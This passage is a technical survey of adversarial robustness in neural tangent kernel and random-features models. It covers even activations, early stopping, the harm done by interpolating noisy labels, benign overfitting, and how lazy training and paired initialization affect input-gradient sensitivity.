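An even activation would not help if the inputs shared a large common mean. Then wⱼ·z and wⱼ·xᵢ would usually have the same sign, so for an activation such as t², φ′(wⱼ·z) and φ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) would too. The first sum would again be of order k, and the factor z·xᵢ in the second term would be of order d instead of √d.

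For centred inputs and n ≤ k ≤ d, the interaction matrix has a norm of about √(kd), up to a logarithm. Multiplying the factors gives

√d · √(kd) · √n / (kd) = √(n/k).

With n = 400 and d = k = 1000, this bound is 0.63. If the average slope were nonzero, the norm of the interaction matrix would be about k√d instead, and the bound would be √n = 20.

The limits on k follow from the same estimates. The small correlation between z and xᵢ shifts the first sum by about k/√d, which is larger than the random part √k once k exceeds d. For k below n, the second term of the column dominates, and the estimate rises to n/k.

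### The universal law and a second conjecture

The theorem matches the universal law's rate of √(n/k) for tangent-kernel models, but the two bounds concern different quantities. The law gives a lower bound on the steepest slope anywhere, while the theorem gives an upper bound on the slope at a typical new input. The law doesn't imply that the typical slope is this large, because an interpolating function can have an exponentially small mean-square gradient, as Bubeck and Sellke pointed out. The theorem also doesn't rule out steeper slopes at some inputs, for instance near the training samples.

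This difference matters because Bombari and colleagues set out to resolve the second conjecture of Bubeck and colleagues, that two-layer networks can reach √(n/k) at every width between about n/d and n. A tangent-kernel model is not a two-layer network, but such a network can approximate it as closely as desired using pairs of neurons with large, opposite output weights.

The more serious gaps are that the theorem controls only a typical slope and covers widths from n to d, whereas the conjectured range ends at about n. The two ranges overlap only near k = n, where the narrow caps had already settled the question. The theorem thus answers a version of the conjecture for typical inputs and larger widths, but the original question is still open for k well below n.

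At the other end of the range, near k = n/d, Bubeck and colleagues had a partial proof that also uses even activations. For an even power q, they take

f(x) = Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ·x)^q,

with inputs of norm 1. At a training input xⱼ, the j-th term equals yⱼ, and the others nearly cancel if n log n is a small fraction of d^q. A network with activation t^q needs only about d^(q−1) neurons to compute this function, and its Lipschitz constant is of order √(n/k). For q = 2, the function is a quadratic form, and its eigenvectors supply the weight vectors of at most d neurons. The fit is approximate, and the argument covers only sample sizes near an even power of d.

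### Both kernels as power series

Dohmatob's lower bound for infinitely wide tangent-kernel models is of order √n, but it assumes a kernel with a linear term. The kernels of even activations lack this term, so the result is compatible with an upper bound below 1 at k = d for those activations. Expanding the kernels in powers of the inner product shows why the bounds differ.

From here on, inputs have norm 1 and first-layer weights have entries of variance 1. The expansion uses the Hermite polynomials

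h₀ = 1, h₁ = t, h₂ = (t² − 1)/√2, h₃ = (t³ − 3t)/√6, …,

which are uncorrelated and have mean square 1 under a standard Gaussian input. Write the activation as φ = b₀h₀ + b₁h₁ + b₂h₂ + …. The coefficient b₁ is the average of tφ(t), which equals the average slope μ by integration by parts.

For two inputs with inner product t, the numbers w·x and w·x′ are standard Gaussians with correlation t. The average of hₗ(w·x)hₘ(w·x′) is tˡ if l = m and zero otherwise. Dividing by k and letting the width grow therefore gives

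random features: κ(t) = b₀² + b₁²t + b₂²t² + b₃²t³ + …

tangent kernel: κ(t) = b₁²t + 2b₂²t² + 3b₃²t³ + ….

The second line follows from the first. The derivative of hₗ is √l · hₗ₋₁, so differentiating multiplies the squared coefficient by l and lowers the power by one. The factor x·x′ in the tangent kernel then raises the power back by one. The linear coefficient is μ² in both kernels.

An even activation has no odd Hermite coefficients because hₗ(−t) = (−1)ˡhₗ(t), an identity listed in *Reverse Engineering the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021). Its linear term therefore vanishes in both kernels. ReLU equals t/2 + |t|/2, so its only odd term is the linear one, with coefficient μ = 1/2. This agrees with the coefficients in *Characterizing the Spectrum of the NTK via a Power Series Expansion* (2022).

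### The gradient at infinite width

The trained model is f(z) = Σᵢ cᵢκ(xᵢ·z), with gradient

∇f(z) = Σᵢ cᵢ κ′(xᵢ·z) xᵢ.

The following calculation for n below d is heuristic because it keeps only the leading term of κ′ at a typical new input, where xᵢ·z is about 1/√d. The kernel is scaled so that the coefficients cᵢ are of order 1.

If κ has a linear term, κ′ is close to a constant and the sum's length is of order √n, as in Dohmatob's bound. Without a linear term, κ′(xᵢ·z) is proportional to xᵢ·z, so each term of the sum is smaller by a factor of about √d and the sum's length is of order √(n/d). For n = 400 and d = 1000, the two rates give about 20 and 0.6.

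At k = d the finite-width theorem also gives √(n/d), up to its logarithm, so the two calculations agree where they meet. Including the constants gives these sensitivities for infinitely wide tangent-kernel models fitted to 400 coin-flip labels in 1000 dimensions:

| Activation | Average slope | Linear share of κ(1) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 0.61 | 0.79 | 16.4 |
| ReLU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.4 |
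| t² | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| cosine | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
| absolute value | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| t³ − 3t | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The last activation, t³ − 3t, is odd but gives the smallest sensitivity. Its average slope is zero, and its kernel starts with the cubic term. This suggests that evenness is sufficient but not necessary for low sensitivity, and that sensitivity depends on whether the average slope is zero. Evenness is still useful in practice because an even activation has zero average slope for Gaussian weights of any variance, whereas t³ − 3t has it only when w·x has variance 1.

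The effect of the slope is also gradual. If the linear term makes up a small share s of the kernel, it contributes about s√n to the sensitivity. For the activation t² plus a small multiple of t, the linear and quadratic terms contribute equally when s is about 2/√d, or 6% in 1000 dimensions.

### Widths above d

As k grows with n and d fixed, the bound √(n/k) falls toward zero, but the infinite-width calculation gives a limiting sensitivity of order √(n/d). For the square activation, a short argument confirms that the sensitivity must stop falling.

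With φ(t) = t², every function that the tangent-kernel model can represent is a quadratic form xᵀMx with a symmetric matrix M, whatever the width. If the model fits n coin-flip labels, then yᵢ · xᵢᵀMxᵢ = 1 for every sample, and these values sum to n. This sum is also the entry-by-entry inner product of M with the matrix Σᵢ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ, whose Frobenius norm is very close to √n because its terms have norm 1 and random signs. So M has a Frobenius norm of at least about √n.

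The gradient is 2Mx, and its root mean square over the sphere is 2/√d times the Frobenius norm of M, which is at least about 2√(n/d). With 1600 samples in 1000 dimensions, this lower bound is about 2.5 at any width k. At least for this activation, the rate √(n/k) therefore cannot continue far beyond k = d, so the proof's restriction to widths of order d reflects a real limit.

Random-features models with an even activation should approach a limit of the same order, but they need many more neurons. By the universal law, a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/d) requires about d² parameters. A random-features model needs about d² neurons to have that many parameters, while a tangent-kernel model needs only about d.

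### Experiments with tanh and the square

Bombari and colleagues repeated their comparison of the tanh and t² activations in tangent-kernel models, using synthetic inputs and images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. With t², sensitivity fell as the number of parameters grew, but with tanh it leveled off, as it had for random features.

The linear term in the kernel predicts the plateau for tanh. The plateau also suggests that Dohmatob's finite-width lower bound, √(n/k), is far too low for such activations. At n = 400 and k = d = 1000, that bound is of order 0.6, but the infinite-width calculation gives 16.4 for tanh. Neither paper proves that the plateau exists.

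The calculation can also be compared with the flat gradient that Dohmatob measured for the absolute value at infinite width. Over the range of that experiment, with noise of variance 1, it gives a rise from about 0.6 to 1.8 for the absolute value and from about 5 to 10 for the ReLU tangent kernel. The rise for the absolute value would look nearly flat on an axis that fits the ReLU values.

### Activations without a proof

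No result here gives a finite-width lower bound of order √n for the tangent kernel when the activation is not even. The theorem's smoothness assumption also excludes ReLU, because its slope jumps at zero. The table's value of 9.4 for ReLU therefore relies only on the infinite-width calculation.

*How Spurious Features Are Memorized* (2023) gives a technique for going beyond even activations. It analyses tangent-kernel features for any nonlinear activation whose slope does not jump, and its proof begins by centring the feature map. The paper studies how much a classifier's output depends on a training sample's label when the input shares only an irrelevant part with that sample. The answer involves the test error and a constant that depends on the size of the shared part and the Hermite coefficients of φ′. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, models with activations dominated by high-order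 coefficients memorized less of the irrelevant part. This result does not bound an input gradient, but the same coefficients control both memorization and sensitivity to perturbations.

### What an even activation cannot learn

If the activation φ is even and the neurons have no bias terms, every random-features model satisfies f(−x) = f(x). The same is true of tangent-kernel models, because replacing x with −x flips the sign of both factors in φ′(w·x)x and leaves the product unchanged. These models cannot learn a linear pattern. If the labels are β·x plus noise and the inputs are symmetric around zero, their best prediction is a constant.

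This restriction matters for ordinary classification. If two classes are equally common, subtracting the overall mean, as the theorem requires, puts the class means at m and −m. An even model must give both points the same output, so it can distinguish the classes only by features that stay the same when the input's sign is flipped, such as differences in how the inputs vary around their means.

Odd activations have the opposite restriction. A tanh model without biases satisfies f(−x) = −f(x), so it can learn linear functions but no even ones. ReLU can learn both linear and even functions, but no odd polynomial component of degree three or higher. Random biases remove these symmetries. For an even activation, they restore a linear term in the kernel, which brings back the sensitivity of order √n.

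An even model also needs many samples to learn the patterns it can represent. A general quadratic form in 1000 dimensions has about 500,000 coefficients, but the theorem covers sample sizes only up to about d. On inputs spread evenly over the sphere, an infinitely wide model with the square activation and 400 samples therefore learns little beyond the average label. When it is fitted to coin-flip labels, its outputs at new inputs are typically about 0.03 from zero, compared with 0.82 for the linear model on the same data.

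This near-constant output is nearly ideal when the labels are coin flips, with an expected squared error of about 1.001, against 1.67 for the linear model. But it would entirely miss a linear pattern in the labels. Even if the kernel has a small linear term, with a share of s = 6% in d = 1000 dimensions, its built-in ridge penalty suppresses a linear pattern until n reaches roughly d/s, or about 16,000 samples.

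## Stopping before the noise is fitted

An even activation lowers the sensitivity of a tangent-kernel model that fits every noisy label, but it also limits what the model can learn. Another option is to leave the activation unchanged and stop training before the model fits the noise. Comparing the model's sensitivity before and after that point also helps separate two possible causes, the architecture and the fit to noise.

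Hou, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks*, made this comparison for infinitely wide ReLU tangent-kernel models with two or more hidden layers. The inputs lie in the unit cube, with a density bounded above and below. Their dimension d stays fixed as the number of samples n grows, so the training inputs fill the cube. The adversarial risk is the expected value, over test inputs x, of the largest (f(x′) − g(x))² that an attacker can achieve by moving x to a point x′ at most r away. Here g is the best possible predictor, so the noise floor does not count towards the risk.

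### Early stopping in a fixed dimension

Suppose that g has smoothness s, meaning roughly that its partial derivatives up to order s have a finite mean square. Hou and colleagues prove that the best adversarial risk any method can guarantee for all such targets is of order

r^(2 min(1, s)) + n^(−2s/(2s + d)).

The first term would remain even with unlimited data, because the model receives only x′, which doesn't determine the x the attacker started from. If g has a slope of about 1, its value at x can differ from its value at x′ by about r, which gives a squared error of about r². A target with s below 1 can change faster, by about r^s. The second term is the usual error in estimating a function from n noisy samples, with no attacker.

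The tangent-kernel model reaches this rate if training stops at the right time and s is greater than d/2. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with very small steps, the model at time t has fitted a share 1 − exp(−tλ/n) of the labels' component along an eigenvector of the kernel matrix with eigenvalue λ. Smooth patterns lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, so the model learns them first. The noise spreads evenly over all n eigenvectors, and most of them have small eigenvalues. Stopping at time

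t = n^((d + 1)/(2s + d))

leaves most of the noise unfitted.

For d = 5, s = 3 and n = 1000, ignoring constants, this stopping time is about 43 and the second term of the risk is about 0.02. Attacks much shorter than 0.15 then add little to the risk, because r² is smaller than the error the model makes anyway. The stopping time depends on s, which is usually unknown, but Hou and colleagues construct a different estimator that adapts to s and loses only logarithmic factors.

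### Training past the stopping time

If training continues until the model fits every label, the adversarial risk grows at least like log(nrᵈ) as nrᵈ tends to infinity. Here nrᵈ is proportional to the average number of training samples within the attacker's reach. As Peng and Yang described for interpolating functions in general, the attacker can move the input onto the sample within reach that has the most extreme noise. The largest of N Gaussian noise values grows like √(log N), so its square grows like log N.

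The same bound holds at any time after n^(6/d + 1), when the model is extremely close to the interpolator. For d = 5 and n = 1000, this time is about 4 million, compared with 43 for the best stopping time. The theorem does not cover the times in between.

Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) had already proved in *Mind the spikes* that a ReLU tangent-kernel model in a fixed dimension of at least 2 predicts poorly, even without an attacker, once its training error is a constant fraction below the noise floor. Its expected error then stays above the floor by a constant amount, however large n is. This holds for gradient flow stopped at any time and ridge regression with any penalty, as long as the training error is that low. The reason is that a function whose norm is no larger than the minimum-norm interpolator's cannot return to g immediately after passing near a noisy label. It stays wrong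 over a volume of about 1/n around each of a constant fraction of the n samples, so the total volume does not shrink as n grows. *On the Inconsistency of Kernel Ridgeless Regression in Fixed Dimensions* (2022) gives a similar result for a class of translation-invariant kernels at any width, even one chosen from the data, so changing the kernel's width does not necessarily help.

The model's slope gets worse faster than its predictions do. Yang (2025), in *Sobolev norm inconsistency of kernel interpolation*, bounds the error of minimum-norm interpolators in norms that also measure derivatives. For the ReLU tangent kernel in d ≥ 2 dimensions, the bound implies that the mean-square gradient grows at least almost as fast as n^(2/d). This is consistent with a simple estimate based on the distance between samples. With n samples, neighbors are about n^(−1/d) apart and their labels differ by about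 one noise standard deviation, so the slope between them is about n^(1/d) and its square is about n^(2/d).

Hou and colleagues computed the exact tangent-kernel dynamics on one-dimensional data, five-dimensional data and a medical dataset with ten features. In all three, the risk fell and then rose during training, both with no attack and with attacks of r = 0.02 or 0.05. Only the one-dimensional experiment can test the logarithmic growth, because with 400 samples, a reach of 0.05 covers about 40 of them in one dimension but fewer than 0.001 on average in five. The rise in higher dimensions is therefore mostly ordinary overfitting.

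They also trained an actual ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons on ten samples. The network followed the target smoothly when they stopped training early, but had sharp peaks at the noisy samples when they trained it to the end. Averaging the predictions over randomly perturbed copies of the input, after discarding extreme values, kept the risk stable in one dimension but worked poorly on the other two datasets.

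### Kernels with narrow spikes

Haas and colleagues found a way to interpolate in a fixed dimension and still predict well. They add a very narrow, spike-shaped kernel to a smooth one. Hou and colleagues use the version

K(x, x′) + h exp(−‖x − x′‖/w), with h = n^(−1/5) and w = n^(−3/d),

where K is the tangent kernel. The width w is so small that the spike at one training input is practically zero at all the others. The second term therefore adds h to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and almost nothing elsewhere, just as a ridge penalty would. Away from the training inputs, the model makes the same predictions as ridge regression with K. At each training input, a spike covers the remaining distance to the label. With 1000 samples in two dimensions, the spikes take up less than a ten-thousandth of the square, so they hardly affect the average error.

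The spikes work as a penalty only if their height h is larger than most eigenvalues of the tangent-kernel matrix, and the smaller eigenvalues are of order n^(−1/d). Hou and colleagues state the result for every dimension, but h = n^(−1/5) is large enough only for d below 5. A constant height would work in any fixed dimension.

An attacker can move a test input onto a spike. The argument about noise values within reach requires only that the function pass through the labels, so the adversarial risk again grows at least like log(nrᵈ). Haas and colleagues show how to get the same effect in a wide network by adding small, rapid oscillations to the ReLU activation. In a fixed dimension, changing the architecture can fix an interpolating model's ordinary predictions but not its predictions under attack.

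### What every interpolating method pays

Peng and Yang also give an exact order for the damage. If a method comes within δ of every label, the best adversarial risk it can guarantee exceeds the best unrestricted risk by a term of order

average over x of E max (|ξᵢ| − δ)²,

where ξᵢ is the noise in label i, the maximum runs over the samples within reach of x, and negative values of |ξᵢ| − δ count as zero. No method can avoid this term, and one simple method pays nothing more: take an optimal estimator and change its values only at the training inputs, by just enough to come within δ of the labels.

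With 100 samples within reach and δ = 0, the largest noise value is typically about 2.7 standard deviations, so the squared error is more than seven times the noise variance. With 10,000 samples it is about 4 standard deviations, and the squared error is about sixteen times the variance. A model that always predicts 0 has bounded error under attack, so with enough data it has lower error under attack than every interpolating model. If a test point has only 0.1 samples within reach on average, the extra error is about a tenth of the noise variance.

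The extra term becomes negligible once the tolerance δ is a large enough multiple of σ√(log n), where σ is the noise standard deviation and n is the number of training samples. This is about the size of the largest noise value in the training set, or roughly 3.4σ for 1000 samples. With a tolerance that wide, the model needs to fit almost none of the noise.

Peng and Yang require the model to fit every label to within δ, whereas a memorizing model only needs a low average error. The triangle inequality gives a weaker bound for memorization. The labels are at a root-mean-square distance of σ from g. If the training error is half the noise floor, the model is 0.71σ from the labels by the same measure, so it is at least 0.29σ from g at the training inputs. If an attacker can reach many training samples from a typical test point, over a distance at which g hardly changes, they can therefore cause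 a squared error of at least about 0.09σ², however much data there is.

In simulations, Peng and Yang compared several methods on 80 samples from the curve x³ − x between −2 and 2, with noise of variance 0.5. The table gives the median squared error over 100 repetitions.

| Method | No attack | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial, not interpolating | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| The same, moved to within 0.91 of each label | 0.072 | 0.203 |
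| The same, moved to within 0.3 of each label | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Local polynomial that interpolates | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Nearest neighbor | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Minimum-norm two-layer ReLU network | 0.823 | 2.639 |

The first three methods differ only at the training inputs, so any difference between them under attack comes only from how they fit the training data. On a second curve with r = 0.1, increasing the sample size from 80 to 300 reduced the non-interpolating local polynomial's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating local polynomial's error from 1.233 to 2.246.

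Peng and Yang also trained an ordinary network with three hidden layers to predict the fuel consumption of cars from their weight and horsepower, using 300 cars for training. Between epochs 30 and 1000, the median test error rose by 14%, from 0.595 to 0.681. Over the same epochs, the error more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042, when an attacker could change each feature by up to a tenth of its range. The error was lowest at epoch 30 without an attack and at epoch 20 with one, so the best stopping time for accuracy was too late for robustness. With all the features as inputs, the attack did less additional damage late in training. The extra features put the training samples farther apart but also improved the predictions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension.

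### Interpolation without noise

*Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) tests whether interpolation is harmful only when labels are noisy, using linear regression with n and d growing in proportion. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors and the labels are exactly β·x, with β of length 1. The attacker can move an input by up to ε, but only perpendicular to β, so the correct label never changes.

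The robust error then follows Hassani and Javanmard's formula, in which the attacker can move the output by ε times the length of the part of the weight vector w perpendicular to β. The minimum-norm interpolator is the projection of β onto the span of the training inputs. With n = 400 and d = 1000, this projection has a component of 0.4 along β and a perpendicular part of length 0.49. For ε = 0.4, the robust error is 0.88, and the best ridge penalty reduces it to about 0.85. With only 125 samples, the interpolator's robust error is 1.09, which is worse than the error of 1 from always predicting 0.

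A ridge penalty shrinks both parts of w. Shrinking the part along β raises the error, while shrinking the perpendicular part lowers it. Without an attack, the two effects count equally and the best penalty is zero. The attacker exploits only the perpendicular part, so under attack some shrinkage lowers the error. Donhauser and colleagues found similar benefits for logistic regression with adversarial training. Flipping some training labels made unpenalized classifiers more robust, because they could no longer fit every label. A well-chosen ridge penalty improved robustness even more.

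They also trained networks with one hidden layer to distinguish the digits 1 and 3, after removing every image that took any of three other networks more than 100 epochs to fit. Early stopping still improved accuracy under attack. They did not prove that early stopping helps in the noiseless case, and their theory does not cover nonlinear models.

However, none of these noiseless results involves an exploding gradient. In the example with 400 samples, w has length 0.63, so the interpolator is less steep than the target function. A projection is never longer than the original vector, and Hao and Zhang (2024) use this fact in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* to argue that large gradients in linear interpolators come from fitting noise.

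### Accurate interpolators with large gradients

Hao and Zhang study linear models under benign overfitting, where interpolation is nearly harmless without an attacker. The inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in very many others. They prove that as n grows, the minimum-norm interpolator's expected error approaches the noise floor, but its adversarial risk tends to infinity for any fixed reach.

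Fitting noise can add little to a model's error on new inputs and still make the model sensitive to small perturbations. For example, suppose the inputs have one strong direction of variance 1 and 40,000 weak directions with a total variance of 1. The labels equal the strong coordinate plus noise of variance 1, and there are 400 training examples. In the weak directions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular vectors of length about 1, so the model can fit each noise value with a separate vector. By Pythagoras, the resulting weights have a length of about √400 = 20. A new input is nearly perpendicular to all of these vectors, so the fitted noise adds only about 400/40,000 = 0.01 to the expected squared error. But an attacker can change the output by about 1 by moving the input 0.05 along the weight vector.

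In general, the squared gradient is at least of order nσ²/T, where T is the total variance in the weak directions. The weak directions act as a built-in ridge penalty of size T on the strong ones. The model can learn the strong directions only if T is much smaller than n, which makes nσ²/T large unless the noise is very small.

In this example, a ridge penalty of τ = 20 reduces the length of the weight vector from 20 to about 1.3 and slightly reduces the excess error. It can do both because the whole signal lies in one strong direction. Hao and Zhang prove that when the input variances and the target's weights both decrease slowly from one direction to the next, any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the ordinary error much larger than that of the interpolator.

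They extend the first result, but not this tradeoff, to two-layer ReLU tangent-kernel models. The ordinary error again approaches the floor while the adversarial risk diverges, provided that the dimension d grows faster than n and the number of neurons grows faster than d². Hou and colleagues object that these assumptions effectively reduce the tangent kernel to a linear model. In high dimension, this happens at typical inputs anyway if the activation has a linear component. That component is also the source of the √n sensitivity.

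Fitting noise can do less harm in classification than in regression. Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, prove that adversarially trained linear classifiers can fit noisy labels and still come close to the best possible accuracy under moderate attacks. The result assumes data from a mixture of distributions and, as Hao and Zhang point out, a low noise level. A classifier also only has to match the sign of each training label, while regression has to match the exact value.

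### From fixed to high dimension

The theorems for fixed dimension do not directly apply to data such as images. The early-stopping result requires a target with more than d/2 derivatives (more than 392 for images of 784 pixels), and its constants depend on d in an unknown way. The divergence result requires training samples within the attacker's reach. For 60,000 uniformly random inputs in a 784-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, the training sample nearest to a test point is about 10 away, and the average one is about 11 away.

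This distance also explains why the activation can matter so much in high dimension. When a perturbation can reach training samples, the noise in their labels makes every interpolating model sensitive, whatever its activation. When it can't reach them, the sensitivity comes mainly from the linear part of the fit, which an even activation removes.

Leaving noise unfitted reduces the damage in both settings. The ridge results show this directly for high-dimensional linear models, and early stopping acts on the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix much as a ridge penalty does. But Hou and colleagues leave open how their rates change when d grows with n, so their stopping time can't be relied on for high-dimensional data.

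## Networks that stay near their random starting weights

Most of the kernel results so far assume that the model's output starts at zero, but an ordinary network starts from a random function f₀. Lazy training corrects f₀ at the training inputs and leaves much of it in place elsewhere. This can produce a large gradient even without label noise.

### What training leaves of the initial function

Let X stand for the training inputs, f₀(X) for the initial outputs on them, and K(z, X) for the row of kernel values between a new input z and each training input. Regrouping the terms of the lazily trained function, f₀(z) + K(z, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X)), gives

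f(z) = K(z, X) K⁻¹ y + [f₀(z) − K(z, X) K⁻¹ f₀(X)].

The first term is the solution that training reaches when the initial function is zero. The bracketed term is the initial function f₀ minus the kernel's interpolation of it from the training points. This difference is zero at every training input, so it does not affect the training error. At other inputs, it is the part of f₀ that the kernel cannot predict from n samples.

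This leftover is easy to see in a linear model whose weights start as independent Gaussians with variance 1. Training changes the weight vector's component in the span of the training inputs and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged. With 400 samples in 1000 dimensions, the perpendicular component is a random 600-dimensional vector of length about 24.5. The component that fits coin-flip labels has length 25.8, so nearly half of the gradient's squared length comes from the starting weights.

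For a ReLU network, take the usual scaling,

f₀(x) = (1/√k) Σⱼ aⱼ max(wⱼ·x, 0),

with output weights of plus or minus 1 and first-layer entries of variance 1. On inputs of norm 1, the output has a typical size of 0.7. About half of the neurons are active, and each contributes a random vector of length √d, so the gradient has a length of about √(d/2), or 22 in 1000 dimensions. The infinite-width calculation for 400 coin-flip labels gives a leftover gradient of about 21, compared with 9.4 for the part that fits the labels.

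The leftover gradient shrinks slowly with more data. Half of the squared gradient of f₀ comes from its linear part, which 10,000 samples nearly eliminate. The other half comes from the even part of ReLU, which is mostly quadratic and takes on the order of d² samples to learn. The leftover gradient is therefore still about 16 at 10,000 samples. Dohmatob and Bietti find a contribution from the starting weights even with unlimited data.

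If the training inputs all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace, part of f₀ remains after any amount of training, lazy or not. Each gradient step changes a first-layer weight vector by a combination of training inputs, so the vector's component perpendicular to the subspace never changes. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) used this in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* to derive a lower bound on the gradient of the network's output with respect to its input. If the subspace has ℓ fewer dimensions than the input space and half of the neurons are active, the component of this gradient perpendicular to the subspace has norm at least √(ℓ/4) for inputs of norm 1.

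Melamed and colleagues report that 153 principal components account for 95% of the variance of MNIST images. If the 784-dimensional images lay exactly in the subspace spanned by those components, the bound would be about 12.6. They also prove that a single perturbation direction can flip predictions throughout the subspace if ℓ exceeds the number of neurons by a logarithmic factor.

### One gradient step flips the prediction

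These calculations concern gradients, and a large gradient does not guarantee that a short step changes the predicted class. Wang, Ullah and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, proved that a short step does change the class for ReLU networks near their starting weights. They use the scaling above and let each first-layer weight vector move by at most C₀/√k, where C₀ is a constant. For any given input of norm 1, one gradient step of length order 1/√d flips the sign of the output with high probability over the starting weights.

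The statement holds for all networks in this neighborhood at once, so it does not depend on the labels, the loss or the training algorithm. Adversarial training cannot help if the weights stay in the neighborhood.

The proof follows the output along the step. Suppose f(x) is positive, and the attacker moves a distance s against the gradient to a point x + δ. Then

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) − s (‖∇f(x)‖ − D),

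where D is the largest change in the gradient within distance s of x. The proof has to show that the output is bounded, that the gradient is of order √d, and that D is much smaller than √d. A step of order 1/√d is then long enough to make the right-hand side negative.

At the start of training, the network's output is a sum of k random terms divided by √k, so it is of order 1. Moving each of the k neurons by C₀/√k changes the output by at most C₀.

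The gradient's length starts at about √(d/2). Moving the weight vectors of the active neurons changes the gradient by at most C₀. It can also switch neurons on or off, which adds or removes weight vectors of length √d. But a neuron can switch at x only if wⱼ·x started within C₀/√k of zero, which is true of only about √k neurons. Their weight vectors point in random directions, so together they change the gradient by much less than √d if the network is wide. Wang and colleagues show that the gradient's length stays above √d/4.

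The change D also comes from neurons that switch, this time because the input moves. A given step of length 1/√d switches a share of the neurons of order 1/√d, up to a logarithmic factor. But the attacker chooses the step after seeing the weights, so the bound must hold for every short step. The proof covers all these steps with a fine grid, which requires the width to lie between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24).

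Ignoring constants, this range is empty until d reaches about 3 million. At d = 784, the lower limit is about 9 million neurons and the upper limit is about 140. The theorem describes how the perturbation scales in very high dimension and gives no guarantee for networks of ordinary size. The upper limit probably reflects the method of proof, both because it comes from a grid that must become finer as the network gets wider and because the leftover gradient does not vanish at infinite width.

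The theorem extends to any distribution of inputs on the sphere. With high probability, every network in the neighborhood has a robust error of at least 0.9, meaning that an attacker with a budget of order 1/√d, up to logarithms, can make it misclassify at least 90% of inputs. The theorem also covers rescaled copies of these networks, which can be far from the starting weights, because multiplying all first-layer weights by the same positive number does not change the sign of the output.

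This result is less informative about networks that memorize, because C₀ stays fixed as the dimension d grows. Fitting 400 random binary labels in 1000 dimensions from a zero start moves a typical neuron by about 30/√k, and this distance grows like √n while the number of labels n is below d. A constant C₀ better describes a network that has learned an easy pattern.

### Experiments on two digits

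Wang and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST, with 12,665 training images and 2,115 test images. They resized the images to between 25 and 784 pixels. Training stopped if any neuron moved farther than C₀/√k from its starting weights, and every network still had a test error below 1%.

With ordinary training and widths of 1000 to 100,000, the gradient grew roughly as √d. The shortest gradient step that changed the prediction shrank as 1/√d relative to the input. At the largest width, raising C₀ from 10 to 40 made this step longer.

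They then trained networks adversarially, projecting the weights back into the neighborhood after every step, and tested them with a stronger attack that takes many gradient steps. With 1000 neurons and C₀ = 10, accuracy under attack fell sharply once the perturbation exceeded about 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images. Slightly larger perturbations reduced it to zero.

A rough calculation gives a similar threshold. About half of the neurons are active on an input, so moving each neuron's weights by C₀/√k can raise the output by about C₀/2. The gradient of the initial function has norm about √(d/2). A perturbation of length C₀/√(2d), or 7/√d for C₀ = 10, is then enough to cancel the output.

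By this estimate, the perturbation a network can withstand grows in proportion to C₀. A second experiment also found that networks were more robust when their neurons could move farther. With full-size images and perturbations of length 0.2, accuracy under attack was close to zero when the limit on movement was small, and the networks became completely robust once the limit passed about 25/√k. Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime.

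But the threshold is a small distance, 0.79 with 1000 neurons, which is less than 3% of the length of a starting weight vector. Wang and colleagues did not measure whether networks that moved farther than this still behaved like their linearizations. They also tested the threshold at only one value of d, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether the critical C₀ is constant or grows like √d, as the rough calculation suggests for a fixed perturbation size.

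### Starting from zero with paired neurons

A network with random weights can still have an initial output of zero. *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* (2019) proposes an antisymmetrical initialization, in which the trained model is the difference between two identical copies of a network, each multiplied by 1/√2. The copies' initial outputs cancel, and the tangent kernel stays the same. In a two-layer network, this is the initialization Bombari and colleagues use, where neurons are paired and the two in each pair have opposite output weights. *Benign Overfitting for Regression with Trained Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2024) also uses this initialization.

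Pairing removes f₀ at every input, along with its gradient. The proof of Wang and colleagues then fails at its second step, because the gradient starts at zero instead of √(d/2). Their theorem therefore does not contradict the robust tangent-kernel models of Bombari and colleagues, which combine paired neurons with an even activation. Both choices matter, as the infinite-width sensitivities for 400 coin-flip labels in 1000 dimensions show:

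| Activation | Paired start | Independent start |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 9.4 | 23 |
| t² | 1.3 | 63 |

Without pairing, the even activation, t², is the more sensitive of the two because its initial function has a gradient of about 2√d. With ReLU, pairing removes the contribution of the starting weights but not the sensitivity from fitting noise.

Pairing can also improve predictions on unperturbed inputs. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2024) shows that, in a fixed dimension, a wide network with an independent start has an error of at least order n^(−3/(d + 3)). For d = 5 and n = 1000, that is about 0.075, ignoring constants, compared with about 0.02 in the early-stopping example, which has a smooth target and a zero start. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (2026) still relies on this kind of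 symmetric start, but shows that the kernel of a deep ReLU network stays close to its infinite-width limit with or without it.

Smaller starting weights have a similar effect. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, reducing the variance of the starting first-layer weights from 1 to 1/(2d) brings the gradient in the unused directions below 1. A penalty on the squared weights also reduces this gradient, since it shrinks the untrained components a little at every step. In their experiments with three-layer networks, including one on MNIST images projected onto 32 dimensions, dividing the starting first-layer weights by a larger factor made the networks more robust to unrestricted attacks but made almost no difference to attacks within the data subspace.

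### Do robust networks exist near the start?

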